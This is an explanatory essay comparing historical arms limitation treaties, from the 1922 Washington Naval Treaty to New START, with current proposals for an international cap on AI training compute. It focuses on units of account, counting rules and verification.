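# Quantitative arms limitation treaties as models for compute caps

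## The treaties, the ceilings they set and the idea of a compute cap

Arms limitation is an agreement between rival states to keep some or all of their armed forces within stated limits. A quantitative agreement sets a numerical limit, such as a maximum tonnage of battleships or a maximum number of missiles or tanks. This limit is called a ceiling, or cap, and what is counted is the unit of account. The leading naval powers signed an agreement of this kind in Washington in 1922. The most recent, the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026.

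A ceiling lets each party keep some of a weapon, whereas a ban allows none. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, for example, banned most American and Soviet nuclear missiles with ranges between those of battlefield and intercontinental weapons. One forbidden missile proves a breach of a ban, but checking compliance with a ceiling requires counting the weapons and agreeing beforehand on what counts as one. Non-proliferation agreements, by contrast, restrict who may hold a weapon. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons but sets no numerical limit on the arsenals of the five states it recognises as having them.

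Some writers on AI policy now propose a ceiling on compute, the calculation that goes into training an AI system. Miotti (2023) set out an early version, which Akash Wasil helped to draft, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a much longer one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and cite the Washington treaty and the START treaty of 1991 as precedents.

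### Eight agreements, 1922 to 2010

In the table below, a capital ship is in practice a battleship or battlecruiser. The Washington negotiators defined it as a warship, other than an aircraft carrier, of more than 10,000 tons or with a gun of more than 8 inches in calibre. Tonnages are standard displacement, the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition and stores aboard but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. A missile launcher is the silo, submarine tube or vehicle from which one missile is fired. In the 1970s the two superpowers counted launchers largely because they could be seen by satellite. A MIRVed missile carries several warheads, each aimed at its own target.

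| Agreement (signed) | Parties | What it capped | Main figures | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | United States, British Empire, Japan, France, Italy | Total tonnage of capital ships and of aircraft carriers; size and guns of each ship | Capital ships: 525,000 tons each for the US and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, 175,000 each for France and Italy | August 1923 to December 1936 | Japan gave notice in December 1934 |
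| London Naval Treaty (1930) | The same five, but the tonnage ceilings bound only the US, Britain and Japan | Total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines | Cruisers: US 323,500 tons, Britain 339,000, Japan 208,850. Submarines: 52,700 each | 1930 to December 1936 | Fixed term ran out |
| Second London Naval Treaty (1936) | United States, Britain, France | Size and guns of each ship; no cap on numbers | Capital ships: 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, or 16-inch if Japan or Italy stayed out | From 1937, with a term to December 1942 | War overtook it in 1939 |
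| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | United States, Soviet Union | Launchers of long-range missiles on land and on submarines | US: 1,054 silos, up to 710 submarine tubes. USSR: 1,618 silos, up to 950 tubes | October 1972 to October 1977 | Five-year term ran out; both sides went on observing it |
| SALT II (1979) | United States, Soviet Union | Missile launchers and heavy bombers, with lower ceilings inside the total for MIRVed missiles | 2,400 each, falling to 2,250 | Never | The US did not ratify it, and gave up observing it in 1986 |
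| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty (1990) | 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact | Tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters in Europe | For each alliance: 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured vehicles, 20,000 guns, 6,800 aircraft, 2,000 helicopters | From 1992 | Russia suspended it in 2007 and left in 2023; NATO members then suspended it |
| START I (1991) | United States, Soviet Union (later Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine) | Warheads, and the missiles and bombers that carry them | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers for each side | December 1994 to December 2009 | Fixed term ran out |
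| New START (2010) | United States, Russia | Deployed warheads, missiles and bombers | 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each side | February 2011 to February 2026 | Russia suspended its part in 2023; the term ran out after one extension |

The 1922 naval figures come from the treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). The 1930 figures come from the treaty text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, with the two classes of cruiser added together. The 1972 launcher numbers come from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

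The British ceiling of 525,000 tons applied to "replacement tonnage", so it would take effect gradually, as new ships replaced old ones. The powers listed by name every capital ship that each could keep, and the British list could therefore total 580,450 tons without breaching the ceiling. The powers had to give up all other capital ships, existing or planned, which meant 30 for the United States, 23 for Britain and 17 for Japan.

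The Washington negotiators also used two sorts of limit. Article IV set a quantitative limit on the total weight of each battle fleet. Articles V and VI set qualitative limits, which restrict how capable each item may be. Article V banned capital ships of more than 35,000 tons, and Article VI banned guns of more than 16 inches. In 1936, with Japan gone from the conference and Italy refusing to sign, the remaining three powers could agree only on qualitative limits.

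### Compute, FLOP and training runs

Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI models. The white paper *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which sets out how governments might halt very large training runs, treats the total compute used in training as a key determinant of what a model can do. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP measure the amount of calculation used to train a model, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure how fast a chip calculates.

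The H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, performs at most about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Sixteen of them, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Gaps this large make it conceivable to monitor only large users and leave small ones alone.

A training run sets a model's parameters, the many billions of adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. Scher and colleagues define the term broadly to include both pre-training, the first long pass over a large body of data, and post-training, the later rounds that adapt the model. Miotti did not define the term and referred to the compute required to develop a system.

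Such definitions matter because one model is often built from another. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), proposes that the compute counted for a fine-tuned model (an existing model trained further) should include its parent's compute as well as its own. The count for a distilled model, which learns from the output of a larger one, should also include the larger model's compute. Trial models that are discarded after training would not count. These are counting rules, which are agreed conventions for how much each item counts toward the ceiling.

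A compute cap has to define even its basic unit, the FLOP. Miotti defined it as an operation on 32-bit numbers and gave no rate for converting other formats. Scher and colleagues count either the equivalent in 16-bit operations or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher, so a developer gains nothing by switching to lower-precision 8-bit arithmetic. The naval treaties made a similar choice when they excluded fuel from standard displacement, and ship designers exploited that exclusion.

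### Why some people want a cap

Advocates of a compute cap think that companies may soon build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental work, and that nobody yet knows how to control such a system. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent, a risk they consider far too high to accept. They favour an international agreement because they estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

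Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and a rule that applies only afterwards would come too late. Compute can serve as a stand-in because a developer can estimate it before a run starts. Large runs also need thousands of specialised, expensive chips from a concentrated supply chain, so outsiders have some hope of finding them.

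*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals of this type, reports that most of them use training compute as a stand-in for ability, but that some researchers distrust it. The link between more compute and more ability rests on observed regularities, known as scaling laws, which could stop holding. Some of these critics would add other measures, such as a model's architecture or number of parameters. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, reply that architecture and training methods are hard to quantify, and that parameter counts track training compute but are harder to monitor. Compute is therefore chosen largely because it can be measured, much as launchers were.

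Someone who rejects the belief about danger has little reason to want the cap. Its advocates acknowledge that it would keep useful AI systems from being built, give up the American lead, expose sensitive information to inspectors and create new powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement did not exist when they wrote.

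### Two drafts and their numbers

Under Miotti's draft, states would prohibit all AI systems, civilian or military, above a "Moratorium Threshold" that starts at 10^24 FLOP. Developers of systems between that and a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards such as security requirements, risk assessments and outside audits. States would report where their large concentrations of chips are and meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, which Miotti expected to come down as better algorithms let developers do more with less compute. A future international agency could adjust the thresholds, and could lift the moratorium on compelling evidence that people can build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

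That draft prohibits possession and use as well as development. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2025, many of them with publicly released parameters. Miotti's wording would ban all of these models.

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, took another course. Their agreement would leave existing models in use and bear on new training:

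| Type of run | Threshold | Rule above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | 10^22 FLOP | Report in advance, obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, use only listed methods |
| Post-training of a model that predates the agreement | 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training run | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, apart from exceptions that the coalition's technical body approves |

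They set the upper limit slightly below the compute used for frontier models at the time. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, had taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. They judged that models below the limit would not be dangerous with the algorithms of 2025, and they wanted a margin in case algorithms improved. The lower limit is the amount of compute sixteen H100s can perform in a week, which is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. Any linked group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s would have to move into a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and each country would have a veto. The agreement would also restrict research on better algorithms because they could undo the cap, and this restriction is probably its most contentious part.

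Other writers choose much higher numbers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, compares eight proposals. Four of them leave the threshold open. The other four would prohibit training above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold spread, and the survey lists one of the two highest under Miotti's name. Aguirre pairs his limit of 10^27 FLOP with a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on the speed at which anyone may run a finished model. The negotiators of 1922 had no disagreement of this size over the American fleet, which they limited to 525,000 tons. The spread suggests that advocates of a compute cap agree on the form of the ceiling but not yet on the level at which danger begins.

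A compute cap of 10^24 FLOP limits each training run, so a state that kept below it could train as many models as its chips and the inspectors allowed. The cap therefore resembles the naval powers' 35,000-ton limit on a single battleship more than their 525,000-ton limit on a state's whole fleet. It is closer still to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which Scher and colleagues also cite. In that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited each underground nuclear test to 150 kilotons but did not limit the number of tests.

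They cite Washington and START to make a narrower point, that states have accepted ceilings below what they already had. Washington led to the scrapping of dozens of capital ships, and START I required each side to retire more than four thousand warheads. The point is sound, but unlike those treaties, their own agreement would not scrap anything that already exists, since it leaves current models in place.

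### What a treaty can serve as a model for

Scher and colleagues make a limited claim for precedent: "it demonstrates that the plan can be effectuated, not that it will be effective". The treaties' drafters worked out mechanisms for defining a category, phasing in a ceiling, exchanging inventories and giving notice of withdrawal. START I added on-site inspections, hundreds of them in its first few years. The treaties also provide warnings, chiefly about where states put their money and ingenuity once a ceiling closed one path.

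These eight agreements are a weak basis for prediction. They are few, and they are not independent, because the same handful of states signed most of them and each set of negotiators worked from the text of the last. The list leaves out talks that produced no agreement, so we cannot tell from it how often rivals fail to agree. We also cannot observe what the navies of 1936 would have been like without the treaty of 1922.

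A treaty provision may also need adjusting when it is applied to a new subject. In the Washington treaty, the powers agreed under Article XXI to meet again after eight years to consider whether technical and scientific developments called for changes. Miotti's draft has the same provision, but with an interval of one year.

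## What gets counted, and what can be checked from outside

Negotiators have to choose what a ceiling counts before they can argue over its level. The unit should be verifiable and relevant, meaning that a state that stays under the ceiling is less of a threat to its rival. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a study of possible AI treaties, defines verifiability as the extent to which the states involved can determine whether the others are complying. Relevance and verifiability often conflict, because the features that make a weapon dangerous, such as the number of warheads under a missile's nose cone, tend to be easy to hide.

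### Tons

The naval powers measured their fleets in tons, a fair guide to fighting strength because a heavier battleship could carry bigger guns behind thicker armour. But a ship's weight was hard to define, since a warship takes on thousands of tons of fuel and water before a voyage and uses up most of it on the way. Standard displacement left out fuel and reserve boiler water, so navies with oceans to cross did not have to give up guns or armour to get range.

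The exclusion also let designers add some protection without using up tonnage. The British battleships Nelson and Rodney, designed to the new limit of 35,000 tons, had compartments along their sides that the crew could fill with water to absorb the blast of a torpedo, and that water did not count toward the limit.

The 1930 London treaty, whose text NavWeaps reproduces, applied the same definition to every surface warship, and for submarines it also left out lubricating oil, fresh water and ballast water. Each power had to tell the others the standard displacement, length, beam, draught (how deep the ship sits in the water) and largest gun calibre of every new cruiser, destroyer or submarine, within a month of laying it down and again within a month of completing it. No power had the right to board another's ships to check.

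It was nearly impossible to check a ship's weight from the quayside. An observer could judge its length and beam well enough, but extra weight shows mainly in the draught. Another thousand tons lowers a cruiser about 620 feet long and 62 feet wide by roughly sixteen inches. The same cruiser might carry two or three thousand tons of fuel, which would lower it by about three feet, and the observer would not know how full the tanks were.

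Some ships exceeded their declared weight. The Washington Treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons each. Italy declared its four Zara-class cruisers at 10,000 tons, but they displaced more than 11,000. Japan's Myōkō class came out around a thousand tons over the limit. Germany, which had accepted the same definitions in agreements with Britain, declared the battleship Bismarck at 35,000 tons when it displaced more than 41,000. Some of the excess was deliberate, and some came from designers misjudging weights. American designers were so anxious to stay within the limit that the cruiser Pensacola came out about 900 tons under it. The British got their best evidence about the Zaras by luck, when one of them, the Gorizia, put into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936.

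A few cruisers that were a tenth over the limit did not overturn the naval balance, so tonnage was a tolerable unit even with weak checks. The excess did put the navies that measured honestly at a disadvantage.

### Silos and submarine tubes

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a harder version of the problem in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969. Each feared the other's nuclear warheads, above all a sudden attack with them, but neither would let the other's inspectors onto its territory. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, intensive research had gone into ways of verifying an agreement without such access. Each side therefore had to rely on what the treaties call national technical means, its own satellites, radars and other sensors observing from outside.

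Satellites could count silos and submarine launch tubes well. A missile silo is a large concrete-lined shaft that takes many months to build and never moves, so a satellite can photograph it repeatedly. Missile submarines come from a few known shipyards, and each launch tube has its own hatch on the deck. Missiles are harder to count because a state can keep spares in any large enough building. Warheads are harder still because they sit under the missile's nose cone, and a missile with three warheads looks much like a missile with one.

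The negotiators therefore limited launchers. According to a June brief by the Congressional Research Service (1982), this choice partly reflected what monitoring could and could not do. Verification had become one of the main things that shaped agreements, as well as a way to check compliance afterwards.

Verification also required that neither side obstruct the other's monitoring. In Article V of the *Interim Agreement* (1972), the part of SALT I that limited offensive missiles, each side promised to use its own sensors lawfully, not to interfere with the other's, and not to deliberately conceal things in ways that impeded verification. The American delegation stated that this applied in particular to submarines being fitted out or berthed, which neither side was to hide under a roof. But the ban on concealment did not require changes to existing construction practices, so a shipyard that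 had always worked under cover could continue to do so.

Counting launchers is a poor way to measure missiles if silos can be reloaded quickly from a nearby stockpile. To address this, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II, 1979) defines normal requirements as one missile per silo and forbids both storing more than that at launch sites and developing systems for rapid reloading. These provisions made it reasonable to count each silo as one missile ready to fire.

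Launchers were thus easy to verify but a poor measure of nuclear strength. Critics of SALT I complained that the superpowers had agreed to count holes in the ground. The Historical Office of the US Office of the Secretary of Defense notes that SALT I limited neither MIRVs nor warheads, and both sides later put many more warheads on the launchers they were allowed.

A December brief from the Congressional Research Service (1982) reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Department seemed to favour throw-weight instead as the "unit of account" for START, the talks that followed SALT. Throw-weight is the weight a missile can send towards its targets: the re-entry vehicles (the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere), the mechanism that releases them, and any decoys. It measures what a missile could deliver however its owner loads it, so a side cannot evade a throw-weight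 ceiling by splitting one large warhead into several small ones. A ceiling would also have constrained the Soviet Union most, because its missiles were larger. But a rival cannot photograph throw-weight and has to estimate it from test flights.

### Counting a missile by its tests

By 1979 the two sides wanted a lower ceiling on MIRVed missiles within the overall one. They still could not look inside each other's nose cones, but each could watch the other's missile tests from nearby radars and ships. They agreed to count missiles by how their type had been tested. If one missile of a type had flown with two or more independently aimed re-entry vehicles, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if others had flown with only one. Likewise, if one launcher had been tested with a MIRVed missile, every launcher of its type counted toward the lower ceiling.

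This rule counts the capability a rival has seen, which can differ a good deal from what is deployed. The United States had tested its Minuteman III missile with seven re-entry vehicles but had never deployed it with more than three. Without further assurance, the Soviet Union had to allow for all seven. The United States therefore declared that it had no plans to test or deploy the missile with more than three during the treaty's term, and would not do so.

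The rule depended on telling types of launcher apart. At two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, silos for single-warhead missiles stood among silos for MIRVed missiles and looked too similar for satellites to distinguish. The two sides agreed to count every silo in both fields as MIRVed, so the Soviet Union's single-warhead silos there also counted against its MIRV limit. For later construction, they required a visible difference in design between the two kinds.

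Aircraft needed a similar rule, because one airframe may serve as a bomber, a tanker or a submarine hunter, and only the bomber counted toward the ceiling. The treaty required "functionally related observable differences", visible features showing that an aircraft cannot do a bomber's job, such as a lack of bomb-bay doors but not a different coat of paint. The Soviet Union was to give 31 Myasishchev tankers such features within six months of the treaty's entry into force. Existing heavy bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft, also had to be distinguishable from those that did not, but any external difference would do. The United States fitted its cruise-missile B-52Gs with rounded fairings where the wings met the body so that Soviet satellites could identify them.

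Counting by tests made the signals from those tests more important. A missile in flight broadcasts telemetry, which is readings of its engines, its acceleration and how its parts are working, so that its engineers can study the flight. A rival who records the broadcast can work out the missile's throw-weight and how many re-entry vehicles it is built to release. Either side could prevent this by encrypting the signal. SALT II allowed encryption except where it impeded verification of the treaty.

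That left open who would decide when a signal was needed for verification. Soviet engineers later encrypted much of their telemetry, and in 1984 the Reagan administration formally accused Moscow of breaking the commitment. When Soviet officials asked which signals the Americans needed, the Americans would not tell them, because the answer would have revealed how much they could intercept.

The two sides removed the ambiguity in START I by changing the default from permitting encryption to banning it. Under the text in the US State Department's *START Treaty*, each side had to broadcast all its telemetry during a test flight, without encryption, jamming or narrow beams, and give the other the recordings afterwards. Each could encrypt its data, or seal it in a capsule for recovery, on at most eleven test flights a year.

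### Counting warheads

The larger change came with START I, which let each side send inspectors to the other's bases to look at the re-entry vehicles on deployed missiles and confirm that there were no more than the number agreed for that type. The crew at the base opened the front of the missile and could cover the re-entry vehicles, so that inspectors could count them without learning how the warheads were built. Other inspections checked the declared numbers of missiles and launchers, or looked for secret assembly of mobile missiles at suspect sites.

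START limited warheads, but the parties calculated the total using counting rules. They listed a warhead number for each existing missile type in a shared database and multiplied it by the number of missiles of that type deployed. A missile was allowed to carry fewer warheads than its listed number, but never more. For a new type, the parties used the largest number of re-entry vehicles seen in its tests, including any release manoeuvres the missile had performed without releasing a warhead.

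The treaty brought back throw-weight as a safeguard against undercounting warheads. A state could have tested a large new missile with one warhead, claimed it as a single-warhead type, and added more in a crisis. The parties therefore set a minimum warhead count for most new types. It was 40 per cent of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of its lightest tested re-entry vehicle, rounded down. A missile with a throw-weight of 4,000 kilograms and a re-entry vehicle of 300 kilograms would count as at least five warheads (1,600 divided by 300 is 5.3), even if it had only ever carried one. The treaty also limited each side's total throw-weight to 3,600 metric tons.

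The parties knowingly undercounted the warheads on bombers. Each American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, though it could carry up to twenty. Each Soviet one counted as eight, though it could carry up to sixteen. These lower counts applied to the first 150 American and 180 Soviet bombers of this type, and any additional ones counted at their full load. A bomber armed with nuclear bombs or short-range missiles counted as one warhead.

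Bombers were discounted partly because they are slower. According to the Congressional Research Service's December brief, the American side argued in 1982 that missiles strike quickly, whereas bombers take hours to arrive and are essentially retaliatory weapons. The discount rewarded a state for keeping its warheads on the slower system. It also reflected how hard bomber weapons are to count, since bombers in peacetime usually stand empty while their weapons are stored in bunkers.

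New START took both tendencies further. It replaced the standard warhead number for each missile type with a count of the warheads actually aboard each missile, which inspectors could check by sampling. Every deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead, whatever it could carry. The table applies both sets of rules to a fleet of forty B-52s with cruise missiles and twenty B-2s with bombs, which is close to the American bomber force under New START.

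| Aircraft | Weapons they could carry | Counted under START I | Counted under New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 B-52s, up to 20 cruise missiles each | 800 | 400 | 40 |
| 20 B-2s, up to 16 bombs each | 320 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 1,120 | 420 | 60 |

A state with these bombers and 1,490 warheads on missiles would be exactly at New START's ceiling of 1,550, but its forces could carry about 2,600. Both governments knew this when they signed. A counting rule that is wrong by a known amount, in a direction both sides accept, is more workable than one that depends on guessing what is stored in a bunker.

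New START's parties also had to decide when a missile stops counting. According to *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*, an American government account of the treaty, the United States expected to have up to two of its Trident missile submarines in long refuelling overhauls at any time. Missiles removed from such a submarine no longer counted toward the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, but its empty tubes still counted toward a separate limit of 800 on launchers, deployed or not.

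### Four ways to count compute

A compute cap could count the calculation in each training run, the chips a state owns, the number of chips linked together in one place, or the electricity they draw. The four are connected by a simple product:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each × share of peak achieved × running time

A developer can therefore reach the same total with many chips quickly or a few chips slowly. The next table covers 100-day runs on Nvidia's H100 chips. It assumes that each chip achieves 40 per cent of its peak speed on 16-bit numbers and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking. Newer chips would need less power for the same run.

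| Size of run | H100s needed for 100 days | Power drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 3 | 4 kilowatts |
| 10^24 FLOP | about 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 29,000 | 41 megawatts |
| 10^27 FLOP | about 290,000 | 410 megawatts |

**FLOP per run** is the most relevant of the four, despite its weaknesses as a proxy for ability. It is almost impossible to verify from outside, because a finished model carries no record of the computation used to train it and satellites can't observe that computation. The total has to be reconstructed through the developer's logs, chips that certify their own use, or inspections.

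**Electric power** can be observed from outside, as missile silos can. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, points out in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that data centres and their power supplies are visible physical infrastructure. But the table shows that the usefulness of this check depends on the level of the cap. A run of 10^27 FLOP needs as much electricity as a medium-sized power station produces, and would be hard to hide. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the drafts by Miotti and by Scher and colleagues, needs about as much as a few hundred American homes, which is too little to find by looking for power lines. Electricity use also shows how hard the chips are working but not what they are working on, so a data centre that trains a forbidden model may look the same as one that answers customers' questions.

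**Chips** are physical objects and are easiest to verify at the factory. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) estimates that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. A chip total shows what a state could do with all its compute, as fleet tonnage did for a navy, but not whether the state will use that compute for one huge run or a thousand small ones. The total also needs a counting rule, because chips differ in speed. The existing stock is not well known either. Estimates by SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg of how many AI chips the Chinese company Huawei made in 2025 differ by half.

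The nearest precedent for tracking chips is START's system for tracking mobile missiles, which could move after a satellite had found them. Each side could station monitors at the other's mobile missile factories to count the missiles as they came out, and each missile had a unique identifier. Road-mobile launchers had to be based in declared areas of no more than five square kilometres, with at most ten launchers in each. Seven times a year, either side could ask the other to bring a sample of launchers or bombers into the open within twelve hours. A register of chips could copy most of this, but it would have to track millions of AI chips small enough to fit in a suitcase, whereas mobile missiles numbered in the hundreds and weighed tens of tons each.

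**Cluster size**, the number of chips linked closely enough to train one model, falls between the others. It limits how large a run can be in a given time, so it is more relevant than a national total of chips. An outside observer can easily see the building that houses a large cluster, but not the cabling that determines whether the chips inside form one cluster or several. Developers can also spread a run over several sites, which Daley calls a problem of accounting and attribution.

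None of the four passes both tests, so proposals combine them. Scher and colleagues set their limits in FLOP but would verify them by tracking chips and checking how they are used. START similarly capped warheads, while much of its verification covered missiles, launchers and factories. This approach works only if the inspected side cannot change the relation between what it declares and what others check. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an overview of verification methods, acknowledges that indirect monitoring is hard to make robust against a determined cheater, especially as algorithms improve and training spreads over many sites. It recommends early research on secure chips instead.

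The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, thinks arms control is the wrong model for AI. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability, which does not suit "count-and-cap" logic, and that rivals compete over inputs such as computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. This is a good argument against trying to count AI itself, but a weaker one against capping inputs, since two of the four it names can be counted, if imperfectly.

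### What the inspector learns

START's inspectors could count covered warheads without learning design secrets. Daley doubts that verification can be separated so cleanly from secrets when the thing being checked is compute. To confirm that a declared run stayed under a threshold, a monitor might want to see how many chips a laboratory has, how they are connected, how busy they are, and some of the training work itself. The monitor could then learn how fast a country can mobilise its compute, which facilities do military work, and how the laboratory organises its most valuable process.

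He takes the general point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because access that reassures a rival also exposes weaknesses. Silos were a fortunate case because they were large, fixed and had no other use. Biological weapons are a hard case because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germs. A large training cluster is visible like a silo, but like a fermenter it shares its building with commercial and secret work.

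Better monitoring tools do not necessarily help verification, because software that can spot a hidden training run in power data and satellite images can also infer a laboratory's schedule from the same data. An inspected state that fears this hands over less data, which makes its rival less certain and leads it to ask for more. Daley proposes designing the monitoring so that information about compliance can be separated from everything else it reveals, and so that the inspected state can verify what information was taken and kept. He calls this filterability, and admits that it is conjecture whether this approach can work against a hostile state.

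AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* instead proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. This method needs no new technology and would probably catch most violations. But it is far more intrusive than anything in START, whose inspectors visited missile bases but did not read missile designers' correspondence. Its feasibility depends on governments fearing superintelligence more than espionage, and its proponents say that political will is what is missing.

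### How much certainty is enough

No system of verification catches everything, so someone has to decide how much doubt to accept. Daley's example is the attempt in 1963 to ban all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and both sides accepted that some inspections would be needed to settle doubtful cases. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgments about how much uncertainty each government could tolerate, though the two sides also disagreed over procedures and wording. The treaty they signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where national technical means were good enough to detect violations. It left out underground tests, which would have required inspectors, and both countries continued those tests for decades.

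The CIA's *SALT II*, a paper on verification, argues that verification is adequate if it protects the substance of the agreement and the state itself, even if it misses some minor breaches. By that standard, the covered shipyard and the undercounted bomber were acceptable, because neither side could have used them to gain a decisive advantage before the other noticed.

A compute agreement would need its own standard for how small a secret run monitors must be able to detect, with what probability, and how soon. Daley expects opponents to treat every conceivable way of cheating as proof that the agreement cannot be verified. Opponents of a complete nuclear test ban did this with the possibility of muffling an explosion in a large underground cavity. Muffling was possible, but how much it mattered depended on assumptions about geology and construction, which each side chose to suit its case.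 Daley wants the two countries to test the monitoring methods together before their positions harden.

His own reference case avoids some of these difficulties by requiring less than a cap. The United States and China would declare training runs above a threshold in advance and let them be monitored, but could still carry them out. He defends monitoring training compute for now, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is finished. He does not expect this to work permanently. Models can gain new abilities by using more compute to answer a question, without a new training run, and a threshold on training would not cover this, just as the 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests.

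The hardest part of monitoring compute is detecting its use early enough. Under START, the parties began to count a new silo when its concrete was poured or twelve months after digging started, whichever came first, so a rival had warning long before a missile could be ready. At the rate assumed above, a thousand H100s would complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about a month. Daley observes that if monitors discover the run after the model has been trained and copied, they gain information but no advance warning.

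## Equal ceilings and unequal ones

Once negotiators have chosen a unit, they have to decide how much each party is allowed. A freeze lets each state keep roughly the strength it had on an agreed date, while an equal ceiling sets the same limit for every state. A ratio such as the Washington treaty's 5:5:3 is usually a freeze with rounded figures.

A freeze gives negotiators less to argue about, because they can measure the strength each state already has, whereas every state can claim to need more. But a freeze also rewards whichever state built most before the cutoff date, and the weaker state has to agree to stay behind. An equal ceiling is easier for a government to defend at home. However, rivals rarely start out equal, so either the stronger one has to give up weapons or the weaker one is allowed to build more.

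### How Hughes arrived at 5:5:3

The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921 by naming the ships that the United States, Britain and Japan should scrap. His proposal rested on four principles. The powers would abandon their building programmes for capital ships, scrap some older ships, take account of each navy's existing strength, and measure that strength by capital-ship tonnage.

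Hughes counted ships under construction as part of existing strength. According to a press report kept by the National Library of New Zealand, a half-finished ship counted as half her size. This mattered because the United States was building far more than Japan. It had 15 unfinished capital ships that would have totaled 618,000 tons, and had already spent more than $330 million on them. Japan had seven that would have totaled about 289,000 tons, and two of those were only a stock of materials.

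The proposal's tonnages give a rough check of how much the answer depended on the counting rule. The shares below count obsolete ships at full tonnage, though a naval expert would have discounted them.

| Ships counted | Japan's tonnage as a share of America's |
|---|---|
| Ships in service, without the new battleship Mutsu | about 63 per cent |
| Ships in service, with the Mutsu | about 68 per cent |
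| All ships, with unfinished ones at full weight | about 56 per cent |

American experts tried several formulae, which put Japan at between 45 and 60 per cent of American strength, according to a December 1921 New Zealand newspaper report in the Papers Past archive. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, a telegram sent that November, Hughes maintained that the true ratio was "nearer 10–5 than 10–6" and that 10:6 was therefore generous. He refused to go higher on "general assumptions of national needs", because that would return the powers to competitive building.

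Hughes applied the principle of existing strength less strictly to Britain, which had the larger fleet. Britain would at first keep 22 capital ships to America's 18, but both would settle at the same tonnage as new ships replaced old ones. The British accepted equality partly because the unfinished American ships, once completed, would have ended their lead.

### What Japan asked for and what it got

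Japan's naval staff wanted a fleet 70 per cent as strong as the American one because its planners believed that an attacking fleet crossing an ocean needed to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender. At 10:7 the American advantage would be 1.43 to 1, just short of that, and at 10:6 it would be 1.67 to 1. The two sides were therefore arguing about whether the United States could expect to win a war in Japanese waters.

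The chief Japanese delegate, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, was more flexible than his staff. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, he saw that mutual limits could suit Japan because they would shrink the American fleet too. The Americans were also reading Japanese diplomatic cables, so they knew how far they could push Tokyo.

Katō accepted 60 per cent, and in return the three powers agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands. Article XIX of the treaty (UK Foreign Office, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, 1924) covered the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutians for the United States, Hong Kong for Britain, and Formosa and several smaller island groups for Japan. It exempted Hawaii and everything west of 110 degrees east, so Britain could still build its base at Singapore.

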